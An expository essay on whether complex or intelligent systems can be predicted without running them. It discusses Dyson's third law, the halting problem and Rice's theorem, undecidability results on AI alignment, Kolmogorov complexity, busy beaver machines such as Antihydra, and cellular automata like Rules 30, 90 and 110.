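# Can Intelligent, Open-Ended Systems Be Predicted Without Running Them?

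## The claim, and what running and analysing a program mean

Predicting what a computer program will do is an old problem in the theory of computation, and it has become a practical one in artificial intelligence. A person can work out what some programs will do by reading the code, but for others nobody knows a better method than running them. Some writers have held that if people can work out in advance what a system will do, that alone shows it is not intelligent.

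The historian of technology George Dyson states this view concisely in *The Third Law* (2019), which lists three laws of artificial intelligence. One, which he credits to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, is that an effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. Another, which he credits to the mathematician John von Neumann, is that a complex system is the simplest description of its own behaviour. The third, which he credits to no one, is that "any system simple enough to be understandable will not be complicated enough to behave ...". He adds the equivalent claim that a system complicated enough for intelligence will be too complicated to understand.

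Dyson argues that the law should not reassure people who think superhuman machines must wait until somebody understands intelligence, because people can build a working brain without a full theory of brains. He concludes that "Provably 'good' AI is a myth" and that people will have to take true AI on faith. He states the third law as a maxim, without deriving it, in an essay about analog computing, where he thinks there is no code for a programmer to inspect.

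### Von Neumann, Turing and Wolfram

Von Neumann was much more cautious than Dyson's paraphrase suggests. In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he discussed Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's result that a network of idealised neurons can carry out any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. He wondered whether the description would always be easier to produce than the network, and gave visual analogy as an example. A straight-sided triangle can be defined in a line or two, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides, gaps in the outline, or only a shaded interior, and each such case lengthens the definition. Triangles are only a tiny part of what people group together by sight. He suggested that a wiring diagram of the visual brain might be the shortest way to say what a visual analogy is, in which case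 the object is "the simplest description of itself".

Von Neumann went further a year later in lectures at the University of Illinois, which the philosopher Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death and published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He said that descriptions are simpler than the automata they describe only while the automata are simple, and that at high complication "the actual object is simpler than the literary description". In support he cited a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, admitting that he was twisting it a little. Burks could not work out which theorem he meant and wrote to Gödel, who guessed that it was the result that nobody can define truth for the sentences of a language within that same language. A description of what a mechanism does may therefore need more abstract terms than a description of the mechanism. Gödel added that this does not mean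 it needs more symbols, and that it may well need fewer.

Gödel gave a better argument for the idea. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other machine, given suitable instructions, and no procedure predicts its behaviour in every case. If a description is complete only when one can compute all the answers from it, a complete description of this machine's behaviour would have to list every case and so would be infinite. Finite mechanisms might approach this limiting case as they grow. Gödel called this von Neumann's conjecture, but Dyson's essay states it as a law.

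In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people know how to order it to perform. Later critics turned this into the objection that a machine can never take us by surprise. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered that machines surprised him frequently, mostly because he had not done enough calculation or had done it hastily. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. A machine can therefore surprise an observer who has not worked out what it will do, even if nothing about the machine is mysterious.

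In the same paper, Turing described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to an untried number. Someone with the program text, however, could have worked out any reply by following the instructions. The program was also in no sense intelligent, so being hard to predict does not show that a system is intelligent. Later in the paper, Turing observed that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, but may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He therefore separated understanding a machine from predicting it, a distinction that is missing from Dyson's law.

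The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram makes an engineering version of the claim in *A New Kind of Science*. He writes that people who build AI systems for particular tasks want to be sure the systems will do those tasks, and therefore design them so that standard mathematics or logic can predict their behaviour. The behaviour is then "forced to be fairly simple", too simple to resemble human thinking. Wolfram's argument resembles Dyson's, but the two disagree about where the complexity has to be. Wolfram suspects that fairly simple rules will be enough for most of the core processes of human-like thought, because simple rules can produce highly complex behaviour. He calls the supposed lack of any shortcut for predicting such behaviour computational irreducibility. "Simple enough to be understandable" may thus refer to a short set of rules or to simple behaviour, and a system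 can have one without the other.

### Three claims that need separate tests

Dyson's law and its ancestors bundle together three claims:

1. Nobody can predict certain systems without running them.
2. Whatever people can fully analyse is too simple to be intelligent.
3. Only by running an open-ended system can anyone learn what it will do.

These claims need different evidence. A proof that one program has no shortcut would establish the first claim but not the others, since that program might be neither intelligent nor open-ended, like Turing's program that replies to one number with another. One system that is both intelligent and fully analysed would refute the second, but the definition of "intelligent" can settle that claim without any evidence. The claim is true by definition if intelligence requires acting in ways the observer cannot foresee, while a page of code refutes it if never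 losing at noughts and crosses is enough. The third claim has the same problem with "open-ended". People use the word for systems that keep producing new things without settling down, but it has several competing formal definitions.

### Running, analysis and shortcuts

A loan calculator can illustrate the terms. The program starts with a debt. For each month, it adds interest and subtracts a payment. When the debt is paid off, it prints the number of months. In this example, the debt is 10,000 dollars, the interest is 1 per cent a month and the monthly payment is 200 dollars.

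*Running* the program means executing it step by step on a given input and observing what it does. It goes round its loop 70 times and prints 70. Somebody who does the same sums in the same order with a pencil is running it too. *Analysis* means deriving a fact about the behaviour from the description of the system, in this case the code, without executing it on the input in question. Some algebra on the monthly rule shows that after *n* months the debt in dollars is

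20,000 − 10,000 × 1.01ⁿ

and this first falls below zero at *n* = 70. The formula is a *shortcut*, a method that reaches a later state or output in substantially fewer steps than the program itself takes: one logarithm does the work of seventy rounds.

Predictions come in three grades. An exact prediction gives the precise output, such as 70 months for this borrower. A statistical prediction gives an average or a probability over many inputs, such as the mean repayment time of a bank's borrowers. It can be obtained by *sampling*, which means running the program on a few hundred randomly chosen loans and averaging the results, or derived from the formula and the spread of loans on the bank's books. A property prediction answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the program ever stops. Suppose the borrower pays only 90 dollars a month, when the first month's interest alone is 100. The debt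 then grows forever, and the program never stops on an idealised machine with unlimited memory. Comparing 90 with 100 proves this, but running the program cannot, because however long it ran, the observer would know only that it had not stopped yet.

The same program can allow one grade of prediction but not another. Suppose the bank rounds the debt to the nearest cent every month. The formula ignores the rounding and may be wrong by almost fifty cents after 69 months, so it no longer predicts the balance exactly. But it still correctly predicts that repayment takes 70 months, because about 131 dollars remain after the sixty-ninth payment and the next one clears them. Calling a system unpredictable is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies which grade of prediction is impossible.

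### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

One comparison showed that the loan program with the 90-dollar payment never stops. But no single checking program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. This task is called the halting problem. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) presents the proof that it can't be solved, which takes only a few steps.

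Suppose a perfect checker exists. We can use it to build a new program, Q, which takes the text of a program P as input. Q first runs the checker to determine whether P would stop if given its own text. If the checker returns yes, Q loops forever. If it returns no, Q stops. Now give Q its own text. If Q stops, the checker must have returned yes, but then Q would loop forever. If Q loops forever, the checker must have returned no, but then Q would stop. Both cases are contradictory, so no perfect checker exists.

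Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a table with a row for every program and a column for every program text used as input, where each cell records whether the program stops on that input. Q reverses every entry on the diagonal, so its row differs from every row in the table, although the table was supposed to contain all programs. A class of questions is *undecidable* if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly.

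Textbooks usually credit the result to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur there and that Turing designed his machines to run for ever. He proved other questions undecidable, including whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, which is equally hard to decide as whether a machine halts. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it is reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

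Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to nearly every other question about a program's behaviour. He proved that a property is undecidable if it depends on what a program computes, rather than how its code is written, and if some programs have it and others don't. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which turns a checker for the property into a checker for halting. One example is the property "returns double the number it receives". To find out whether some program M stops on input *w*, one can write a new program that receives a number, simulates M on *w*, and returns double the number if the simulation finishes. This new program has the property if M stops, and otherwise never returns anything. A perfect checker for the property would therefore solve the halting problem, which is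 impossible. The same construction works for other properties, though if a program that never returns anything has the property, one applies the argument to the opposite property.

These strong results rule out any single method that works for all programs, but writers on AI often take them to be stronger than they are. For every proposed checker there is some program on which it fails. The proof builds that program from the checker, so a different checker fails on a different program. Neither theorem identifies a program on which every method fails. For one particular program and input, the answer is yes or no, so either a one-line program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct, though it may be hard to know which.

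The theorems also don't show that running a program is better than analysing it. Running a program can confirm that it stops but never that it runs for ever, so people can only know the latter by reasoning. By contrast, whether a program stops within a million steps is decidable, because one can run it for that many steps and check. Undecidability does not settle whether there is a faster way to find out.

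Wellesley College's lecture slides *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007) give two ways of coping with Rice's theorem, which are restricting the kind of system or accepting a conservative approximation. A conservative checker may reject a harmless program or leave it undecided, but it never passes a faulty one. Such tools come from static analysis, the study of how to find facts about all possible runs of a program without running it. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato use "analysis" only for finding true statements about a program, and "verification" for checking a given statement. Both count as analysis in the broad sense used above, but the difference matters in practice because confirming that the 90-dollar loan never ends is easier than coming up with that claim.

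The restricted route is directly relevant to Dyson's remark about provably good AI. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem to show that no checker can examine an arbitrary AI system and determine whether all its outputs satisfy a given "judge" function. They also describe systems that can be proved to satisfy the judge. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its computation, so a filter can run the judge on each output and replace any rejected output with a harmless default. The combined system then satisfies the judge on every input, and proving this does not require understanding the network.

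Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee has limits. It does not hold when the network runs inside a loop, as it does in an autonomous agent, unless something forces the loop to end. The filter may also make the system less useful. Above all, somebody has to write the judge, and writing a function that captures what people mean by "good" is the harder part of the problem. Dyson may be right that nobody will prove an AI good. If so, the reason will probably be the difficulty of defining "good", since his third law, even if true, does not prevent people from proving particular properties of systems too complicated to understand.

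Melo and colleagues also mention a brute-force alternative. A fixed network takes inputs of a fixed length, *L* bits, so one could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each result. This makes the question decidable, but the method is useless in practice because an input of only 1,000 bits gives about 10³⁰¹ cases. It also means running the system on every possible input rather than analysing it.

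### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity, introduced in the 1960s, is an exact counterpart to von Neumann's "simplest description". The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*. A one-line program can output a million alternating 0s and 1s by printing "01" half a million times. But if a million coin tosses are recorded as 0s and 1s, almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself will output it. This is because there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than *n* − *k* bits, and each outputs at most one string, so fewer than one in 2ᵏ of all *n*-bit strings have a program that short. For example, fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string. The choice of programming language changes K(*x*) by at most a constant that does not depend on *x*.

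K measures a program's length, not its running time. The first million binary digits of π look as random as coin tosses, yet a short program can print them. Wolfram similarly points out that simple rules can produce complex behaviour, so a short description of a system doesn't by itself guarantee a faster way to predict its behaviour than running it.

A program already describes its own behaviour, so the shortest description of that behaviour cannot be longer than the program. If descriptions are programs, then von Neumann's conjecture can at most mean that some programs do not compress, because no shorter program behaves the same way. Such a program may still be easy to predict. For example, a program might store a million coin tosses and, given a number from one to a million, return the toss in that position. A program that behaves the same way is unlikely to be much shorter, but a reader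 can easily see that this one always stops, that it always answers 0 or 1, and where in the list each answer is stored. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore different from resistance to prediction, and Dyson's law needs a link between them that the definition of Kolmogorov complexity does not provide.

### One premise, opposite conclusions

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith start from nearly the same premise as Dyson, that intelligence exceeds what people can model, but reach the opposite conclusion. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), they argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. By this term they mean AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, or that copes with the human environment about as well as humans do. They reason that building it would require technology with an intelligence comparable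 to that of humans, which engineers could get only by emulating the human brain and nervous system in software. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour, and nobody can construct such a model for a complex system like the brain. They conclude that neither the emulation nor artificial general intelligence is possible. They compare the hope for it to the hope for a perpetual motion machine, and they also rule out machines with the general cognitive performance of a crow.

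Dyson infers that people may build an intelligence without understanding it, while Landgrebe and Smith infer that people cannot build one at all. The disagreement is over whether building one requires a predictive model. Dyson denies that it does, and evolution supports him, since it produced nervous systems without a model of anything. Turing's proposal to educate a simple "child machine", with a teacher who does not follow what happens inside it, also assumes that no such model is needed. Landgrebe and Smith address this objection in parts of their book, where they reject routes other than emulation. Their conclusion depends on that rejection far more than on the mathematics of complex systems, because a proof that nobody can model the brain rules out only projects that begin by modelling it.

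The perpetual motion comparison is weak because conservation of energy rules out every way of building such a machine, while the lack of a predictive model rules out only one way of building an intelligent one. Landgrebe and Smith also devote a chapter to why machines will not master human language. Developers built today's large language models by training networks on text, without starting from a predictive model of a speaker's brain, and these systems converse fluently on most subjects. One can dispute whether they meet the book's definition of general intelligence, but it is much harder to deny that engineers can produce a competence without first being able to model it, and the evidence on this point favours Dyson.

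## Busy beaver machines and the limits of deciding tiny programs

The proof that no program can solve the halting problem does not establish how small a program can be and still leave people unable to work out whether it stops. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó turned this question into a contest between Turing machines called the busy beaver game.

A Turing machine has a head that reads and writes one cell at a time on an endless tape, where each cell holds a 0 or a 1. The machine is in one of *n* states at each step. A table has up to two entries for each state, one for reading a 0 and one for reading a 1. Each entry fixes what the machine writes, whether the head moves one cell left or right, and which state comes next. If the table has no entry for the current state and symbol, the machine halts. Radó defined S(*n*) as the largest number of steps taken by any *n*-state machine that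 starts on a tape full of 0s and eventually halts.

No program can compute S(*n*) for every *n*. Anyone who knew S(*n*) could find out whether any *n*-state machine halts by running it for S(*n*) steps, because a machine still running after that would never halt. A program that computed S would therefore solve the halting problem. People can still work out individual values, and by 1983 they had the first four: 1, 6, 21 and 107.

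### Settling five states

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is the maximum by showing that every other five-state machine either halts no later or never halts.

There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state tables, but most differ only in entries that the machine never uses or in the names of the states. The proof avoids these duplicates by starting with an empty table and filling in an entry only when the machine reaches it. Each way of filling it gives a new machine to examine. If a machine never reaches another empty entry, the remaining ones can stay blank. This leaves 181,385,789 machines, of which 48,379,894 halt and 133,005,895 do not.

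Running a machine is enough to show that it halts. For the others, the researchers wrote *deciders*, programs that examine a machine for a limited time and return "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". The decider for loops is the simplest. Consider a machine with two states, A and B, and these instructions:

- In state A, on reading 0, write 1, move right and go to B.
- In state A, on reading 1, leave it, move right and stay in A.
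- In state B, on reading 0, write 1, move left and go to A.
- In state B, on reading 1, halt.

Its first eight steps, with the starting cell numbered 0, are:

| Step | State | Symbol read | Head position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | A | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | B | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | A | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | A | 1 | 3 |

Steps 5 to 8 repeat the states and symbols of steps 1 to 4, two cells further right. The decider looks for two such identical blocks in a row and then checks the head positions. Here the head begins each block further right than it has ever been, so the cell under it and all the cells beyond still hold 0s. During the block it never goes left of where the block began, so nothing written earlier can affect it. After step 8 the head is at position 4, in state A, with only 0s under it and to its right. The next four steps must therefore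 repeat the block, as must every four after that, so eight steps are enough to prove that the machine never halts. Blanchard and colleagues prove a more general version that covers machines whose heads go back over old cells.

The loop decider proved that 126,994,099 of the machines never halt. Another decider, which keeps track of only a few cells on either side of the head, settled 6,005,142 more and left 6,654. When the head moves and this decider needs the contents of a cell it has not kept, it considers every possibility it has already seen in that position. It builds a list of local situations that includes all those the machine can reach, and perhaps some it cannot. If the list stops growing and no situation on it leads to a missing instruction, the machine never halts. Static analysis uses the same kind of conservative approximation.

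Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it enters a loop, and each round of that loop takes more than eight billion steps. A computer running at a billion billion steps a second since the Big Bang would not have reached the loop yet, so researchers know about the loop only from analysing the machine.

With so many cases, a mistake in one decider could have ruined the result. Earlier work had been hard to check. For the last few machines, Allen Brady's 1983 proof that S(4) is 107 relied on long printouts, which he examined until he was satisfied that none of the machines would stop. The five-state proof instead runs inside Coq (now called Rocq), a program that checks every inference in a formal proof. A contributor known only as mxdys released it in 2024, building on two years of work by an online group,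 the Busy Beaver Challenge. Coq verifies that the deciders are correct, lists the machines and runs the deciders on them, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq needs to check only a 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions. The ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing accepted the paper for its 2026 meeting, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin on the group's wiki.

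### A run too long for any computer

The six-state record is so large that it needs special notation. The expression 10↑↑*k* means a tower of *k* tens, each the exponent of the one below. Thus 10↑↑2 is ten billion, and 10↑↑3 is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The number 10↑↑4 has far more digits than there are atoms in the universe, as Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* points out. In June 2025 mxdys found a six-state machine that halts after more than

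10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8.10))

steps, the current lower bound for S(6) in BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. The innermost expression is a tower of slightly more than eight tens, in a notation that allows fractional heights. Its value gives the height of a second tower, whose value gives the height of a third. No physical computer could follow this run step by step, yet mxdys proved that it ends.

The five-state champion shows on a smaller scale how this is possible. In 1993 Pascal Michel proved that its table amounts to a short calculation, which Brubaker describes in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*. The calculation starts with *x* = 0 and repeatedly checks the remainder when *x* is divided by 3. If the remainder is 0, *x* becomes (5*x* + 18)/3. If it is 1, *x* becomes (5*x* + 22)/3. If it is 2, the machine halts. The values run 0, 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on, and after fourteen updates *x* is 12,284,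 which leaves remainder 2. These fourteen updates replace 47 million machine steps, and Michel's proof also gives formulas for the number of steps each update represents.

Such rules come from patterns on the tape. The two-state machine above, when in state A, crosses any block of 1s without changing it, so a single rule covers the crossing for blocks of any length. Suppose a different machine has two blocks on its tape, and each round trip of the head adds two cells to the first block and removes one from the second. By induction, if the blocks start with *a* and *b* cells, *b* round trips leave a first block of *a* + 2*b* cells and no second block. If the machine then turns the long block into a new second block and starts again, the length at least doubles each time. Repeated doubling gives exponential growth, and repeating that process gives towers of exponents. Each layer of repetition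 adds one rule to the proof, however many steps the rule replaces.

The prover must also determine which rule applies next, and that often depends on the remainder when some enormous number is divided by 3. For a power of 2, the remainder is 1 if the exponent is even and 2 if it is odd, so the exponent's last digit is enough to find it without writing the number out. BusyBeaverWiki describes this technique for an earlier champion, which Pavel Kropitz found in 2022 and which runs for more than 10↑↑15 steps. To follow this machine, a simulator has to prove the rules itself and calculate remainders through fifteen applications of them.

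These proofs are true shortcuts, because they show that a machine halts, and after roughly how many steps, even though nobody could run it for that long.

### Antihydra

The six-state machine called Antihydra also reduces to a few lines of arithmetic, but nobody has been able to show whether it halts. After some preparatory moves, it works on a number *x* that starts at 8. If *x* is even, it replaces *x* with 3*x*/2. If *x* is odd, it replaces *x* with (3*x* − 1)/2. Both cases amount to multiplying by one and a half and rounding down:

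*x*ₖ₊₁ = ⌊3*x*ₖ/2⌋, with *x*₀ = 8

Antihydra also counts the even and odd values it reaches, and halts if there are ever more than twice as many odd values as even ones. Equivalently, a balance starts at zero, rises by 2 for each even value and falls by 1 for each odd one, and the machine halts if the balance drops below zero.

| Round | *x* | Even or odd | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | even | 2 |
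| 2 | 12 | even | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | even | 6 |
| 4 | 27 | odd | 5 |
| 5 | 40 | even | 7 |
| 6 | 60 | even | 9 |
| 7 | 90 | even | 11 |
| 8 | 135 | odd | 10 |

The rule doesn't obviously favour even or odd values. If they occurred at random like fair coin tosses, the balance would be a random walk that gained half a point a round on average. Let *p* be the probability that such a walk ever falls one point below its present level. It falls a point on the next step with probability ½. Otherwise it climbs two points and must then fall three, which has probability *p*³. So *p* = ½ + ½*p*³, and for a walk that drifts upwards the relevant solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. After the eighth round the balance would have to fall 11 points, which would have probability 0.618¹¹, or about one in 200.

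In simulations since then, the balance has passed a billion. Blanchard and colleagues estimate that Antihydra now has about a 4.84 × 10⁻²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁵ chance of ever halting. Busy beaver researchers call it "probvious" that the machine never halts, using the mathematician John Conway's blend of "probabilistic" and "obvious". The estimate is not a proof, because the values of *x* are not random. Each one follows from the last, and they might contain a hidden regularity that eventually produces a long run of odd numbers. Blanchard and colleagues warn that bad probabilistic models can predict with certainty that a machine will halt even when researchers have proved that it never does.

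A proof would have to constrain the order of even and odd values over infinitely many steps, and mathematicians have no good tools for this. The best-known problem of this kind is the Collatz conjecture, from 1937. It is the claim that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. People have checked every starting number up to at least two billion trillion, but nobody has a proof.

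Brubaker explains that Antihydra doesn't quite encode the Collatz conjecture, as some accounts claim it does. The conjecture concerns every starting number, while Antihydra has only one, and nobody knows how to turn a solution to either problem into a solution to the other. Antihydra is closer to the variant of Collatz that multiplies odd numbers by 5 instead of 3, when that variant starts from 7, because both problems require proving that something never happens in a single sequence. The variant's values seem to grow without limit from 7, but nobody has proved that they do.

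If Antihydra never halts, running it cannot show this, however many steps it takes, just as running the 90-dollar loan program could not show that the debt is never repaid. Researchers have followed Antihydra for more than 270 billion steps and found nearly equal numbers of even and odd values. This fits the random-walk argument but does not prove that the machine never halts.

### The undecided machines

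The six-state enumeration contains about 33 billion machines. In May 2023 the list of undecided ones had 1,458,704 entries, and by 30 October 2026 it was down to 608, according to BusyBeaverWiki. The latest figure counts a group of machines once if researchers know that either all of them halt or none do. Counted individually, 1,303 machines remain. Long runs still settle some cases. In February 2026 a contributor called prurq found a machine that halts after about 30.5 trillion steps.

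Researchers call machines like Antihydra *cryptids*, meaning that whether they halt appears to be a hard mathematical problem. Some cryptids almost certainly halt, but only after runs too long to simulate. Even an informal argument gives no clear answer for one six-state machine, which has an estimated two in five chance of halting.

Researchers can find a compact rule for a machine's behavior without learning whether the machine halts. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин*, an October 2026 article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports on a system that Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge built around the language model Gemini. The system looks for repeated patterns in simulations, conjectures arithmetic rules from them and proves the rules in Lean, a proof checker similar to Coq. It found rules for eleven six-state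 machines that nobody had documented before. The rules describe the machines exactly and cover many steps at a time, but nobody yet knows whether any of the eleven halts.

### Machines beyond standard set theory

Turing machines with more states can encode famous problems directly. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A 25-state machine checks each even number in turn and halts only if it finds a counterexample. Proving the value of S(25) would therefore require settling Goldbach's conjecture.

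The usual axioms of mathematics are not enough to settle whether some machines halt. Most mathematicians work within Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, usually with an extra axiom called choice that makes no difference here. One can build a machine that goes through all possible proofs in ZF and halts only if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, meaning free of contradictions, the machine never halts. But ZF cannot prove this, because the proof would also show that ZF is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent ZF cannot prove its own consistency. ZF also cannot prove that the machine halts, assuming that ZF proves only true statements about such machines.

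Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit machine for which ZF cannot settle whether it halts. It had 7,910 states and relied on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman, who has not published a proof of it. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, others had reduced the number of states to 432 by August 2025, and it fell to 215 within a few days in October 2026. Vladimir Reshetnikov produced the 215-state machine, which has been formally verified in Rocq. ZF therefore cannot prove the value of S(215), and the smallest *n* for which it cannot prove the value of S(*n*) is between 6 and 215.

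Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had conjectured that ZF cannot determine the busy beaver value for 20 states. After the six-state record of June 2025, he wrote in a comment under *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should lower his estimate. The estimate is a guess based on the behaviour of a few machines, and the proven limit is still more than ten times higher.

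Independence from ZF limits only what can be proved from one set of axioms. A mathematician who accepts stronger axioms that imply ZF is consistent can prove that the 215-state machine never halts. The question is then whether those axioms are true. Running the machine would help only if ZF were inconsistent, because it would then eventually find a contradiction and halt.

### Running, analysis and intelligence

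The busy beaver machines do little to support the claim that people can predict certain systems only by running them. Running easily settled most of the five-state machines that halt, since 99.99 per cent of them do so within 4,100 steps. But it could never have shown that the 133 million others don't halt, and it is physically impossible to run the six-state champion to completion. Neither running nor proof has so far settled whether Antihydra halts. It is more defensible to claim that nobody has any way to find out whether some very small programs halt.

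Even that may be temporary. In 1963 Radó called the four-state problem "entirely hopeless at present", and twenty years later Brady published a solution. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. Blanchard and colleagues proved it, and now predict in the same spirit that nobody will ever prove S(6). Because of Antihydra, they have a better reason than Radó or Brady had, but no theorem shows that Antihydra is beyond every method.

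Antihydra is not intelligent. It multiplies a number by one and a half, rounds down and keeps a tally, and a table of six rows describes it completely. Yet people who have the whole table still have not determined whether it halts. Turing's number-answering program was also unintelligent, but it baffled only people who could not read its text. Antihydra is compatible with Dyson's law that intelligent systems are hard to understand, because the law does not imply that unintelligent systems are easy to understand.

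## Cellular automata with and without a shortcut

Antihydra is hard because the question about it covers infinitely many steps. For any fixed number of steps, running the system gives the answer, and the only question is whether there is a quicker way. Cellular automata are a good test of this because some have a shortcut that a reader can check by hand, while others with equally short rules have no known shortcut.

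A one-dimensional cellular automaton is an endless row of cells, each white (0) or black (1). At every step, a cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colour combinations, so a rule is a list of eight outcomes, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbers the rules by reading the eight outcomes as a binary number, starting with the outcome for 111.

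| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The outcomes for Rule 90, for example, are 01011010, which is 90 in binary.

### Rule 90

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black exactly when one of its two neighbours is black and the other is white. Its own colour makes no difference. Suppose row 0 has a single black cell, at position 0. Row 1 then has black cells at −1 and 1. Row 2 has black cells only at −2 and 2. The cell at 0 is white because both its neighbours in row 1 were black. Row 3 has black cells at −3, −1, 1 and 3, and row 4 has them only at −4 and 4.

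The pattern is Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers coloured black. Each number in Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it, so it is odd exactly when one of those two is odd and the other is even. This matches the condition for a black cell under Rule 90. Entry *k* of row *t*, counting from 0, is the binomial coefficient C(*t*, *k*), the number of ways to choose *k* things from *t*. The cell at position 2*k* − *t* of row *t* is therefore black exactly when C(*t*, *k*) is odd. For *t* = 12 and *k* = 4 the coefficient is 495, which is odd, so the cell at position −4 of row 12 is black.

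For row 1,000,000 and *k* = 64, the coefficient has 295 digits, but there is no need to work it out. Consider two steps of Rule 90 together. A cell's colour after two steps depends on the cells two places to its left and right. It would also depend on the cell itself, but that cell counts twice, once through each neighbour, and the two contributions cancel. Two steps are therefore equivalent to a single step in which the neighbours are two places away. By the same argument, four steps are equivalent to one step with neighbours four places away, and so on for every power of two. One million is the sum of seven powers of two:

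1,000,000 = 524,288 + 262,144 + 131,072 + 65,536 + 16,384 + 512 + 64

Seven jumps are enough to get from row 0 to row 1,000,000. Each jump replaces every black cell with two, one to the left and one to the right, at a distance equal to the number of rows jumped. Different choices of left and right always lead to different positions, so nothing cancels and the row has exactly 2⁷ = 128 black cells. For each of them, *k* is the sum of the powers for which the jump went right. A cell is black exactly when *k* is a sum of some of the seven powers, or in binary, when *t* has a 1 wherever *k* has a 1. The cell for *k* = 64 is black because 64 is one of the seven powers, while the cell for *k* = 1 is white because 1 is not a sum of any of them. By the same test, the cell for *k* = 4 (0100 in binary) is black in row 12 (1100).

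Running Rule 90 to row 1,000,000 would take about a trillion cell updates, but the test only compares two binary numbers of at most twenty digits. The jumps also work from any other starting row. A cell on row 1,000,000 is black if an odd number of the 128 starting cells that the jumps connect to it are black.

### Rules 30 and 110

Under Rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's colour if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both white, and the opposite colour otherwise. From a single black cell, the next three rows are 111, 11001 and 1101111, and most of the pattern soon looks random. In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram recalls that when he had a computer run the whole family of rules in 1981, he expected simple rules to produce simple behaviour, and Rule 30 surprised him.

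The jumps that work for Rule 90 fail for Rule 30. They depend on calculating what each black cell produces alone and then combining the results. Under Rule 30, two adjacent black cells produce 1101, but combining what each produces alone gives 1001. No shortcut to an arbitrary cell of Rule 30 is known. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, could see no reasonable way to write down the *n*th row directly.

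A statistical prediction for Rule 30 is easy, however. If fair coin tosses decide the colours of the starting row, every cell on every later row is black with a probability of exactly one half. Changing a cell's left neighbour always changes the cell's next colour, whatever the other two cells are. It follows that changing the leftmost starting cell that can influence a later cell always changes that later cell's colour. Since a fair coin toss decides the starting cell's colour, the later cell is equally likely to be black or white. We can therefore make this prediction even for row 1,000,000 without running the automaton.

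*A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) describes Rule 110, a cellular automaton in which a white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. Small structures move across a regular background and collide. Cook had earlier proved that these collisions can simulate any Turing machine, which makes Rule 110 universal. He encodes the machine and its tape in a central pattern, with one repeating pattern extending endlessly to its left and another to its right.

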